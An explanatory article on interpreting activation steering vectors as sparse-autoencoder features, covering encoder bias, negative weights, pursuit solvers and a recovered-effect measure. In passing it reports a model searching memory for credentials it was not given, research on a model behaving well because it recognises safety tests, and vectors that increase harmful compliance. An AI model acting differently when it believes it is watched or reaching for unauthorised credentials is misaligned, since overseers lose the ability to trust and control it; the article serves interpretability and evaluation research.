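# When explaining an activation edit in terms of features changes what the edit does

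## Activation edits, features, and what a feature explanation claims

An activation edit changes a language model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while the model runs. It doesn't change the weights or the prompt. The simplest and most common edit adds one fixed vector, which can make the model flatter more, refuse more often, or start translating into Spanish. Researchers usually compute this vector by averaging over many prompts, which doesn't tell them what the vector contains. To find out, they rewrite it as a short weighted sum of *features*, directions in activation space that a second network has learned and that people or other models have labeled. But adding the rewritten vector to the model often has a different effect from adding the original. The effect may be weaker or stronger, or there may be side effects that the original lacked.

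### Steering vectors and task vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A change to the residual stream, accidental or deliberate, can therefore affect everything the model computes afterwards.

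A *steering vector* is a vector that someone adds to the residual stream to push behaviour in a chosen direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives the recipe in its smallest form: run the model on a prompt about love, run it on a prompt about hate, and subtract the second activation from the first. One pair is noisy, since two prompts always differ in more than the intended respect. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over large sets of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; the first prompt ends with the letter for yes and the second with the letter for no. The vector is the mean difference:

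v = (1/N) Σ [a(q, y+) − a(q, y−)]

Here N is the number of pairs, q is a question, y+ is the ending that shows the behaviour, y− is the ending that shows the opposite, and a(·) is the activation at the answer letter in one chosen layer. To steer, the researcher multiplies v by a number and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt.

The slang question belongs to a set on corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. On held-out questions of this kind, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding v raised this to 0.83, and subtracting v lowered it to 0.45. Larger multipliers lowered the quality of the model's free text, so Panickssery and colleagues used modest ones.

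Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common and leaves everything that differs between them on average. The researcher may have wanted only part of that difference. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector on biomedical text and found that it pushed the model towards scattered topics, including immune signalling, mouse models and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

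Much of the evidence on feature explanations concerns *task vectors*, which are a kind of steering vector. (The term's older use, for directions in a model's weights, doesn't apply here.) Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will probably continue with "slow". The prompt doesn't state the task, so the model must have inferred it from the examples. The arrows are a convenient place to look for what it inferred, because at each arrow the model is about to perform the task. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) average the residual stream at the arrows, in one middle layer, over many prompts for the same task. When they add this average at the arrow of a prompt that has no examples, such as "fast →", the model still tends to answer with the opposite.

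In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the activation at the last arrow and used it to replace the corresponding activation in the prompt without examples, rather than adding to it as Kharlapenko and colleagues do. Across 18 tasks and several models, this single vector preserved around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

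The antonym vector has to act by setting off a computation in the later layers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) has a short argument that adding the vector can't directly turn each word's representation into its antonym's. If it did, adding v to "hot" would give "cold", and adding v again would give "hot". Then 2v = 0, so v would be zero. How the later computation works is still mostly unknown, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls the mechanism "poorly understood", which is a good reason to want a description of what the vector contains.

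### Features and sparse autoencoders

The vocabulary for such descriptions comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation and tries to rebuild it from a few active units out of a very large set. Two equations define it:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x-hat = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets weak and negative values to zero. The result f lists the activation strength of every feature, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its strength, to give the reconstruction x-hat. Together, the columns are called the *dictionary*. The dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues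 released for Google's Gemma 2 models have from about 16,000 to about a million features, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extends the collection to Gemma 3.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make one quantity small. In the Gemma Scope version this is

‖x − x-hat‖² + λ · (number of active features)

where x is an activation from ordinary text and λ sets the price of each further feature. Other SAEs penalise the sum of the strengths in place of the count, as in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). Either way the objective rewards two things, closeness to x and a short list of features. The model's next word doesn't appear in it. Nor does any steering vector, or the effect of adding one.

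This omission matters because errors of the same size can do different amounts of damage. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the usual measure of reconstruction quality ignores the causal effect of the errors. Their main test instead replaces x with x-hat in the running model and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Many SAEs do well on this test. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a standard SAE for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features and about 38 active at a time, scores 96.2% on a scale where 100% means the replacement doesn't worsen predictions. But this test also uses activations from ordinary text. A steering vector is a difference between activations and is usually much shorter than any of them, so running it through the encoder can produce a list of features that mostly reflects the bias b_enc. Good reconstruction of text activations is therefore weak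 evidence about edits. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) treats it as settled background that features trained for reconstruction "need not be causally useful for steering".

A person, or more often another language model, labels a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and writing down what they share. For example, Kharlapenko and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "and" in "hot and cold", and on similar words in phrases like "import and domestic", so they read it as a feature for producing antonyms. Such a label describes when the encoder activates the feature, but an edit puts a decoder direction into the model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting part of an SAE and the decoder as the generating part. What a feature detects and what it generates often match. When Anthropic's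 researchers increased the activation of a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge, as Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls. However, the training objective doesn't guarantee this match for every feature.

### The remainder and the recovered effect

A *feature explanation* of an edit picks some features from the dictionary and gives each a weight. Multiply every chosen direction by its weight, add up the results, and you have a vector, v-hat. Whatever v contains beyond that is the *remainder*, r:

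v = v-hat + r

This identity holds for any explanation, even one chosen at random, because r is defined as v minus v-hat. It is useful for keeping track of what the labels leave out. They describe only v-hat, but the edit that changed the model was v, which includes r.

The remainder r need not be small. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) counts how many features it takes to account for given shares of the squared length of five steering vectors in a model with 35 billion parameters. The most concentrated vector, meant to make the model act more autonomously, needs 48 features for half of its squared length, 228 for 90% and 315 for 95%. These are small fractions of the 16,384-feature dictionary, but they are a lot of labels for a person to read. A list of the vector's top ten features leaves more than half of its squared length in r.

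Whether that matters depends on what r does, which is a question about behaviour. So choose a behavioural measure m: the probability of the corrigible answer, say, or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Write m(0) for its value without any edit. The *recovered effect* is

(m(v-hat) − m(0)) / (m(v) − m(0))

with the layer, the tokens, the multiplier and the test prompts the same throughout. The numerator is the change that the explanation's vector produces and the denominator is the change that the original produces. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, use the same ratio for parts of a steering vector, under the name of effect retention. Kharlapenko and colleagues apply a formula of the same form to circuits, which are sets of connected features, and call 1 the ideal score.

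In the corrigibility figures for Llama 2, m(0) was 0.57 and m(v) was 0.83, a change of 0.26. If a feature explanation's vector brought the probability to 0.70, its change would be 0.13 and the recovered effect would be 0.5. If another explanation's vector brought it to 0.96, the recovered effect would be 1.5, which is as much of a mismatch as 0.5. The second vector may well be a success for someone who only wants a corrigible model, but it fails as an account of v, because a reader who used it to predict the behaviour of the original edit would be wrong by half the true effect. Values above 1 do occur in practice, particularly when researchers tune the weights of the features for performance, as in the task vector cleaning of Kharlapenko and colleagues, which often outperforms the original vector.

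The ratio is unreliable when the original edit has little effect, because that effect is the denominator. Adding the sycophancy vector to the same Llama model, for example, moved the measured score from 0.63 to 0.60, which is the wrong direction. With a change of only 0.03, noise alone could give almost any v-hat a ratio of 2 or −1. In such cases, the two raw changes are more informative than their ratio.

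### Three claims that come apart

Someone who presents a feature explanation may be claiming that v-hat is close to v, that v-hat has the same effect as v, or that the labels describe v's effect. The recovered effect tests the second claim. Writers and readers easily mistake one of these claims for another, and an invented case shows why they shouldn't.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The dictionary has a feature A, of length 1, pointing along the first axis, and a feature B, of length 1, pointing along the second. The later layers of this model happen to ignore the first axis completely. Along the second axis, every unit added makes the model refuse 10% more of all requests. Unedited, it refuses 10%. The edit is v = 10A + 2B, so the edited model refuses 30%, and nothing else about it changes. A carries the label "formal wording", because formal texts activate it. B is active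 on passages full of "sorry" and "I'm afraid I can't"; one team labels it "apologies" and another labels it "declining a request". Four explanations of v are on offer:

| Explanation | Labels | Share of squared length left in r | Recovered effect | Do the labels describe what v does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10A | formal wording | 4% | 0 | no |
| 2B | apologies | 96% | 1 | no |
| 4B | declining a request | 100% | 2 | yes |
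| 10A + 2B | formal wording, apologies | 0% | 1 | no |

Explanation 10A is very close to v but has no effect on the model's behaviour. 2B reproduces the behaviour exactly, although it leaves out nearly all of v and its label is wrong. 4B has the right label, since v makes the model decline requests, but it has twice the effect of v, and its remainder is as long as v. In the last row, v-hat equals v, so there is no remainder and the recovered effect must be 1 on any measure. A reader of the labels would still expect formal, apologetic prose, although the model has only become less willing to help.

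The same gaps appear in real models, though less neatly. Gao and colleagues built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, with the possible answers "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They then split each vector into the part lying in the few directions to which the answer letters' scores are most sensitive, and the rest. The first part held 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the measured effect. It isn't a feature explanation, because its directions come from gradients and have no labels. But a feature explanation can likewise be a poor approximation when judged by closeness to the original vector and still keep nearly all of the effect.

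The vectors were supposed to push the model towards a meaning, such as "expected". But when Gao and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that "expected" moved from C to B, the push largely stayed with the old letters. After the reassignment, the change along the original letters was 3.07 on their scale of log likelihood, while the change along the intended meanings was −0.97, slightly in the wrong direction. The name "expected" matched how the vector was made but misdescribed what it did, and nobody could have detected this from any score under the original lettering.

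Single features can mislead in the same way. In its April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an episode in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. A feature labelled as unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Strongly amplifying this feature suppressed such searches, although one would guess from the label that it makes them more likely. The model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to go on. The label was therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding the feature, even though it fairly summarised the text on which the feature was active.

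### What people want the explanation for

The most practical reason to explain an edit in terms of features is to foresee its side effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite two examples from earlier work. A vector for happiness made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias increased a model's age bias. An engineer who could see a vector's parts might catch such effects before running the edit. This use depends on both the labels and the remainder r, because a side effect that comes from r has no label to identify it.

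Another reason to explain an edit in terms of features is to repair it. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, hope that breaking vectors down into features will help to build more precise ones, and perhaps explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Hiramatsu and colleagues made a vector from the difference between unsafe and safe answers, expecting it to make models comply with harmful requests, but it mostly didn't. Using an SAE that they had trained on such differences, they found directions in the vector that corresponded to *rejecting* requests, and removed one. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score on a benchmark of harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352. In the other three combinations of model and layer the gains were much smaller, the smallest being from 0.006 to 0.008. An explanation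 used for repair only needs to identify one part of v correctly, and the altered edit can be tested directly.

The most demanding use is to support a claim about the model itself. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers worried that the model behaved well partly because it recognised safety tests as tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how they steered with SAE features related to evaluation, and with vectors from contrasting prompts about real and fictional scenarios, to reduce how often the model remarked that it was being tested. Such an experiment aims to show how the model acts when it thinks the situation is real, which requires the edit to remove the suspicion of being tested and leave the model's other dispositions unchanged. If the vector also weakened or strengthened the model's general caution, that change could itself cause or prevent a rise in bad behaviour,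 and the result would be weak evidence of what the suspicion had been hiding. A feature explanation can rule this out only if its labels are true of v, the vector that went into the model, and r contains nothing that matters.

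## Passing the edit through the encoder

The obvious way to explain a steering vector v in terms of features is to give it to the SAE as if it were an activation, since it has the right number of entries and the features already have labels. Early attempts gave mixed results. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported that a steering vector for weddings in GPT-2 XL could be only partly interpreted this way. Some features in such decompositions looked irrelevant, and removing them sometimes improved the steering. Task vectors rebuilt this way often worked badly. In November 2024, Mayne and colleagues gave two reasons for these failures, both of which follow from the encoder's arithmetic.

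They used a corrigibility vector for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the vector from 290 of the dataset's 340 prompt pairs and tested it on the other 50. They chose layer 14 because adding the vector there shifted the model's answers most. For the SAE, they used the 16,384-feature Gemma Scope SAE for that layer, which has about 173 features active on an ordinary token.

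### What the encoder returns for a vector of zeros

Mayne and colleagues made steering vectors for seven behaviours and found that all seven were far shorter than the activations on 200,000 tokens of ordinary text. When the encoder computes W_enc v + b_enc for a steering vector v, the first term is therefore small, and the bias largely determines which features are most active.

A simple test is to encode a vector of zeros. Any feature that comes out active must have been activated by the bias. The table shows every feature in the top five for either the corrigibility vector or the zero vector. In this type of SAE, a value above the feature's threshold passes through unchanged, so the difference between the two columns is what v contributed.

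| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector | Contribution of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five | at least 11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 | −0.49 or lower |

Feature 4888 ranks first on both lists, and about 94% of its strength on the corrigibility vector would be there without the vector. Features 4888 and 15603 are also the top two features for the other six behaviours. For sycophancy and survival instinct, the top five features are the same as the zero vector's, in the same order. A reader could probably explain from the labels on the sycophancy list why those features make a model flatter people, but the explanation would fit a vector of zeros equally well.

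Mayne and colleagues conclude that the decomposition reflects only the bias. This is a little too strong, since feature 12695 gets at least 11.90 from v and may well be a real part of it. But a reader can't identify it without comparing the list with the zero vector's. The refusal vector shows how misleading the raw list can be. Feature 7589 ranks fourth, at 14.12, even though the refusal vector lowers it by 5.68 from the 19.80 it gets from the zero vector.

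### Why a longer vector doesn't help

The table suggests that scaling v up to a normal length won't work. Multiplying v by ten would multiply its contribution to feature 4888 by ten, which makes the feature's value before the threshold 89.06 + 59.8, or about 149. On ordinary text that value averages close to zero, so the longer vector is even further from anything the SAE was trained on.

The reason lies in what the bias is for. Write μ for the average activation, w for the weights with which the encoder reads one feature, and b for that feature's bias. For an ordinary activation x,

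w·x + b = (w·μ + b) + w·(x − μ)

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates w·μ, a shift that is identical for every input, from w·(x − μ), which depends on what the input contains. If the shift is large and nothing offsets it, the feature is on or off whatever the text. In a trained SAE the bias does the offsetting. Mayne and colleagues found that random text is, on average, strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888, and that the SAE has learned a bias of 86.20 to bring the total back to about zero. (By the encoder's equation, the zero vector should score exactly the bias, and the paper doesn't explain why it scores 89.06 instead. The gap is too small to affect the argument.)

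Both sides of the subtraction that produces v contain μ, so it cancels. The bias remains and offsets a shift that is no longer there. Multiplying v can't restore μ. A very large multiplier would make the bias negligible, but it would also make the thresholds negligible. These lie between 1.12 and 9.86 in this SAE and keep weakly matching features off. Without them, every feature with a positive reading would switch on, which could be half of the dictionary and too many features to explain the edit.

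*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the encoder as a single step of a standard algorithm for sparse approximation, which helps explain the zero vector's list. In that step the encoder is applied to x − b_dec, where b_dec is the constant that the decoder adds at the end, and a trainable bias then replaces the explicit subtraction. On this account, an encoder that receives v decomposes v − b_dec. When v is short, this is nearly −b_dec, so the features at the top of the list are those that would cancel the decoder's constant. A trained encoder may follow the derivation only roughly, but the derivation suggests that the list is a reasonable decomposition of v − b_dec rather than of v.

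### Features that the edit pushes down

The second failure would remain if every bias were zero. Suppose that SAEs are right about ordinary activations, so that each is a sum of feature directions d_i with weights that are zero or positive. Write c_i+ for the weight of feature i on the positive prompt and c_i− for its weight on the negative one. Then the difference between the two activations is

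Σ (c_i+ − c_i−) d_i

and the weight of any feature that is stronger on the negative prompt is below zero. An encoder of the usual kind can't return such a weight. It returns 0, the same value that it gives to a feature with no connection to the edit.

Mayne and colleagues found that, of the features active on either the positive or the negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. Among the 100 features with the largest average differences in magnitude, 58 had negative differences for corrigibility, and between 44 and 56 did for the other behaviours. A share near half is expected because the researcher decides which prompts to call positive, and swapping the two sets turns v into −v and flips every sign. The encoder's output therefore cannot represent roughly half of the features that distinguish the two sets of prompts.

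The encoder also represents some of what it misses as a different feature. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the edit pushes it down, but the encoder gives it 0.00. Feature 3517 is rarely active on either kind of prompt, yet the encoder finds it in v. The two features' directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so they are nearly opposite, and a push away from 14004 is mostly a push towards 3517.

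Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let the dictionary have two features of length 1 with that same cosine:

d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (−0.82, 0.572)

There is no bias, and the encoder reads each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the input. The edit pushes the first feature down by one unit and does nothing else, so v = −d1 = (−1, 0). The readings are

d1·v = −1, which the encoder sets to 0

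d2·v = 0.82, which it keeps

The explanation's vector is therefore v-hat = 0.82 d2, or about (−0.67, 0.47), and the remainder r is about (−0.33, −0.47). The remainder has length 0.57, and since v has length 1, the relative error is 57%. The explanation accounts for two thirds of v's squared length, but it leaves out the feature that the edit was built from and consists entirely of a different one. No other choice of nonnegative weights would reduce the error, because adding any positive amount of d1 moves v-hat away from v, and 0.82 is already the best weight for d2.

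Mayne and colleagues suggest in an appendix that whether the edit means "more d2" may depend on the activation to which it is added. For the activation 3d1, the encoder gives d1 a value of 3 and d2 a value of 0. Adding v lowers d1 to 2 and leaves d2 at 0, so the edit means less d1. For the activation d2, the encoder gives d1 a value of 0 and d2 a value of 1. Adding v leaves d1 at 0 and raises d2 to 1.82, so the same edit means more d2. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the model behaves differently in the two cases. If it does, a single list of features can't describe the edit on all prompts, and a description that holds for the prompts used to make v may fail on others.

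### Later fixes

The most direct fix for the second problem is to allow negative weights. The SAE that Zhu and colleagues propose keeps the features with the largest readings regardless of sign, and they show one feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes another design with signed weights. It explains that when weights can't be negative, each two-way concept takes up two features that are never active together, although a single coherent direction could have represented it.

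Zhu and colleagues tested their SAE on four language models and found that it had lower reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs at most levels of sparsity. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same design reconstructed worse than its ordinary counterpart on the small language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, possibly because of differences in training. So it is unclear whether signed weights improve SAEs in general.

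Signed weights only partly fix the problem for steering vectors. In the two-dimensional example, an encoder that keeps the single largest reading of either sign returns d1 at −1, which is correct. If it keeps two readings, it returns d1 at −1 and d2 at 0.82. Their sum misses v by 0.82, a larger error than before, because the readings overlap and the sum counts part of v twice. Training could reduce this double counting in a real encoder, but the encoder would still have a bias fitted to ordinary activations, so the first problem would remain.

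Hiramatsu and colleagues address the first problem by changing the training data. They pair each activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts, subtract, and train a small SAE on the differences. A steering vector made from the same data therefore resembles the SAE's training data. They also drop the decoder's bias, so every reconstruction consists only of feature directions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also trains an SAE on differences, but between a fine-tuned model and its base model. It keeps both biases, but training fits them to differences rather than whole activations.

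The weights in the SAE of Hiramatsu and colleagues still can't be negative. That probably does less harm here, because all the training differences run from negative to positive examples, and something the edit reduces can get its own feature pointing the other way. But the dictionary has only 16 features and is specific to one pair of datasets. Its features also come without labels, so Hiramatsu and colleagues steer the model with each feature's direction and have a language model describe how the answers change.

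Other repairs use an existing dictionary. One is to encode the positive and negative activations separately and then subtract the results, which Mayne and colleagues suggest and *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) does. Another is to fit the weights to v without the encoder.

No one seems to have directly replicated Mayne and colleagues' measurements on another family of models. The problem with signs should appear whenever an SAE with non-negative weights is applied to a difference of activations. How far the bias dominates is less certain, since it depends on the sizes of the biases and of the steering vectors, and another SAE might do better. Mayne and colleagues compare lists of features and don't steer with the rebuilt vectors, so their results don't show how much of the behavioural failure each problem causes.

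### Checking a list of features

Plausible features are easy to find, so a list of them is weak evidence of what an edit does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on a trained language model and on one with random weights, which has learned nothing. For the corrigibility vector, almost any feature related to software, consent or AI assistants would look plausible, because all its questions are about changes to the model being asked.

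So the list for v is evidence about v only if other vectors give different lists. The first vector to try is zero, which takes a single pass through the encoder. Encoding random vectors with the same length as v then shows which features would appear for almost any input of that size. These vectors should go through the same selection and labelling as v, because selection alone can make results look good. Hiramatsu and colleagues ran a similar control, putting randomly chosen differences from their training data through the filter they had used on their SAE's directions. The filter alone explained part of the improvement over the plain steering vector, although the SAE's directions did better than the random differences in most settings.

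Neither comparison would expose the mistake in the two-dimensional example. The zero vector gives an empty list, random vectors give lists that vary, and d2 at 0.82 would look like a real finding about v. Encoding −v as well would help, because it returns d1 at 1, the feature that v pushes down. With a real SAE, one can also check whether the listed features are active on the prompts that produced the vector, a check that feature 3517 would have failed.

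## Choosing features to match the vector

The encoder fails on steering vectors, but its dictionary is still usable because the feature directions and their labels don't depend on how the weights are found. A researcher can search for the weights directly, encode the prompts used to make the vector instead of the vector itself, or train a small new dictionary on differences between activations. These methods are all meant to bring v-hat close to v, and none of them accounts for what either vector does to the model.

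### Gradient pursuit

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that older methods solve a new optimisation problem for every input, while an SAE's encoder computes its answer in a single pass, which is faster but less precise. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the encoder, usually one matrix followed by a simple function, may miss a better list of features. The trade-off makes sense for encoding billions of tokens, but a researcher with one steering vector to explain has time for a slower method.

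Lewis Smith's part of Google DeepMind's April 2024 update proposes keeping the SAE's dictionary and discarding its encoder. What remains is a problem of *sparse approximation*: choose at most k features and their weights so as to minimise

‖v − Σ w_i d_i‖²

Finding the best answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Trying every set of three features from a dictionary of 16,384 would mean checking about 730 billion sets. Practical methods therefore build the list one feature at a time. The simplest, *matching pursuit*, starts with the remainder r equal to v and takes the dot product of r with every feature direction, each of length 1. It adds the feature whose dot product is largest in absolute value to the list, with that dot product as its weight. It then subtracts the weighted direction from r and repeats.

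*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates what Mallat and Zhang proved about this procedure. After each step, r is perpendicular to the feature just added. The error keeps falling, and v-hat approaches the part of v that the dictionary can express.

Matching pursuit never revises a weight after assigning it, which causes errors when features overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and the edit is v = 2a + b = (2.6, 0.8). The dot products with v are 2.6 for a and 2.2 for b, so matching pursuit picks a first and gives it a weight of 2.6. This weight is too large because part of b also points along a. The remainder is (0, 0.8), which gives b a weight of 0.64. Both features are correct, but their weights should be 2 and 1, and v-hat misses v by a distance of 0.48.

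*Orthogonal matching pursuit* avoids this by refitting all the weights with least squares each time a feature joins, which gives exactly 2 and 1 here. Smith used a cheaper variant called *gradient pursuit*. It picks features in the same way, but replaces the exact refit with one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For every feature on the list, let g_i = d_i·r, and let g_i = 0 for all the others. Then

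c = Σ g_i d_i

s = (c·r) / (c·c)

w ← w + s g

The step size s is the value that most reduces the error along that direction. In the example, the first two steps again give weights of 2.6 and 0.64, but a third lowers the weight of a to 2.22, and further steps bring the weights closer to 2 and 1. A step can pick a feature already on the list, as the third does here, so k steps occasionally return fewer than k features.

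Smith chose gradient pursuit because it runs well on the chips that run language models. The exact refit is practical when explaining a single vector. Neither method has a bias term, so a vector of zeros gives only zero dot products and an empty list. Feature 4888 tops the encoder's list for every behaviour that Mayne and colleagues tried, but either method can list it only if v has a component along its direction.

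Smith tested the method on ordinary activations, not on steering vectors. With the same number of features, gradient pursuit preserved more of the model's ability to predict text than the encoder did. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the learned directions matter. But a dictionary with far more directions than the activations have dimensions can rebuild almost any vector with enough features. A small remainder is therefore informative only if we also know how many features it took and how many a random vector would need.

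### Features the model may not use

A stronger method for breaking an activation into features can give a worse explanation. According to Smith, Anthropic's researchers chose SAEs over stronger methods in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) because they feared that a stronger method would find "features" that the network doesn't use. A language model has only a few operations per layer to read its own activations, so it probably can't run an iterative search. If finding a feature takes such a search, the model's later layers may be unable to find it.

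Smith takes this concern seriously but thinks it applies much less when the dictionary comes from an ordinary SAE. Using an ordinary SAE addresses the concern about the individual directions, but not about the choice among them. Suppose half of the positive prompts behind an edit contain legal language, the other half contain safety warnings, and no prompt contains both. The average difference is v = a + b, where a is the feature for legal language, b is the feature for warnings, and the two are perpendicular. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature m for legal warnings, which points halfway between them. The dot products with v are 1 for a, 1 for b and 1.41 for m. The solver picks m, which leaves no remainder, so the search ends. The explanation is exact and has only one label, but m may not have been active on any of the prompts.

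Smith compared the activation strengths that gradient pursuit and the encoder gave to one feature across many inputs. The strengths agreed closely when the feature was strongly present but were barely correlated when it was weak. Smith didn't know whether the weak activations were noise or real signals that the two methods detect differently. This suggests that when a steering vector is explained by a long list of features, the weakest ones are less trustworthy, because another solver might well choose different ones.

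### What negative weights repair

Smith's version of gradient pursuit sets negative weights to zero after each step, to match how SAEs represent activations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the edit is v = −d1, a solver restricted to positive weights makes the same mistake as the encoder and picks d2 at 0.82. If negative weights are allowed, the solver picks d1 at −1 and leaves no remainder. Mayne and colleagues regard the sign problem as the more fundamental one because dropping the encoder doesn't solve it.

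Allowing both signs makes the right answer available but also adds competitors. The vector −d1 equals 0.82 d2 plus a remainder of length 0.57. If the dictionary happens to contain a feature d3 that points along this remainder, then

−d1 = 0.82 d2 + 0.57 d3

The left side describes the edit as less of one feature, and the right side describes it as more of two others. Both sides are the same vector, so they are equally close to v and have identical effects on the model, and no steering experiment can distinguish them. The solver will choose −d1 because it uses fewer features, which is a reasonable preference but not evidence about the model. The prompts would provide better evidence. If d1 is active on the negative prompts, and d2 and d3 are active on neither the positive nor the negative prompts, then "less d1" better describes how the edit arose.

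Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found feature weights whose signs passed a check of this kind. They worked with LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, and made steering vectors by subtracting the average activation for a source class of images from the average for a target class. Adding a vector towards pizza while the model processed an image of hay bales on a farm made it describe a picnic. To explain such vectors, they optimised signed weights over a dictionary of about 32,000 features, rewarding high cosine similarity with v and penalising the number of features used. Fewer than 100 features approximated the steering vectors well, while random vectors needed many more. Features with positive weights were active on images of the target class, and features with negative weights were active on images of the source class.

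With as few as 20 features, the rebuilt vectors kept most of the originals' steering effect. Rajaram and colleagues compared the vectors by the trade-off between steering and coherence over a range of strengths. This is a fair way to compare how well the vectors steer, but it could hide a difference in strength. The recovered effect would reveal that difference because it uses the same multiplier for both vectors. The test of the labels was also easy because both ends of each vector were familiar visual categories, whereas corrigibility has no such obvious opposite.

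*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) builds interventions from signed sums of feature directions. It notes that steering successfully with such a sum shows that a few dictionary directions can produce a useful intervention, but doesn't establish that any one feature represents a single meaningful concept when it is naturally active.

### Encoding the prompts and subtracting

There is a way to get negative weights without a solver. Encode every positive activation a+ and every negative activation a−, and give each feature the difference between its average strengths:

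w_i = mean f_i(a+) − mean f_i(a−)

The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, which its bias is suited to. A feature that is stronger on the negative prompts gets a negative weight. Every feature on the list was active on at least some of the prompts. The decoder's bias cancels in the subtraction.

The cost, as Mayne and colleagues point out, is that each difference now depends on two reconstructions, each with its own error. Write e+ and e− for the parts of a+ and a− that the SAE fails to rebuild. The explanation's remainder is then

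r = mean e+ − mean e−

These errors can be large compared with v even when they are small compared with an activation. If an activation has length 100 and the SAE misses 4% of its squared length, the error has length 20, which could be as long as v. Whatever the two errors have in common cancels, and averaging shrinks errors that vary at random from prompt to prompt, but the systematic difference between the errors on the two sets of prompts remains. The dictionary therefore misses some of what distinguishes the two sets, and this may be what the edit is meant to change.

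Kissane and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. Their refusal direction was the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They rebuilt it with two SAEs of the same size, one trained on general text and the other on conversations with chatbots. On conversations, the general SAE explained 75% of the variance in activations, not far below the chat SAE's 81%. But the chat SAE's version of the refusal direction was much closer to the original, and its features made more sense. The two with the largest positive weights, 1.55 and 0.92, were active at the end of harmful requests, and a feature for the end of harmless instructions had a weight of −0.79. The general SAE's top features were active at the end of the assistant's answers and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

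Kissane and colleagues also combined subtraction with fitting. They took the k features with the largest absolute differences and refitted their weights to the refusal direction by least squares. The general SAE needed more than 32 features to get closer to that direction than the chat SAE got with one. This hybrid is a sensible compromise because the prompts determine which features are eligible, which excludes a feature like m in the legal-warnings example, and the refit corrects weights that the encoder got wrong.

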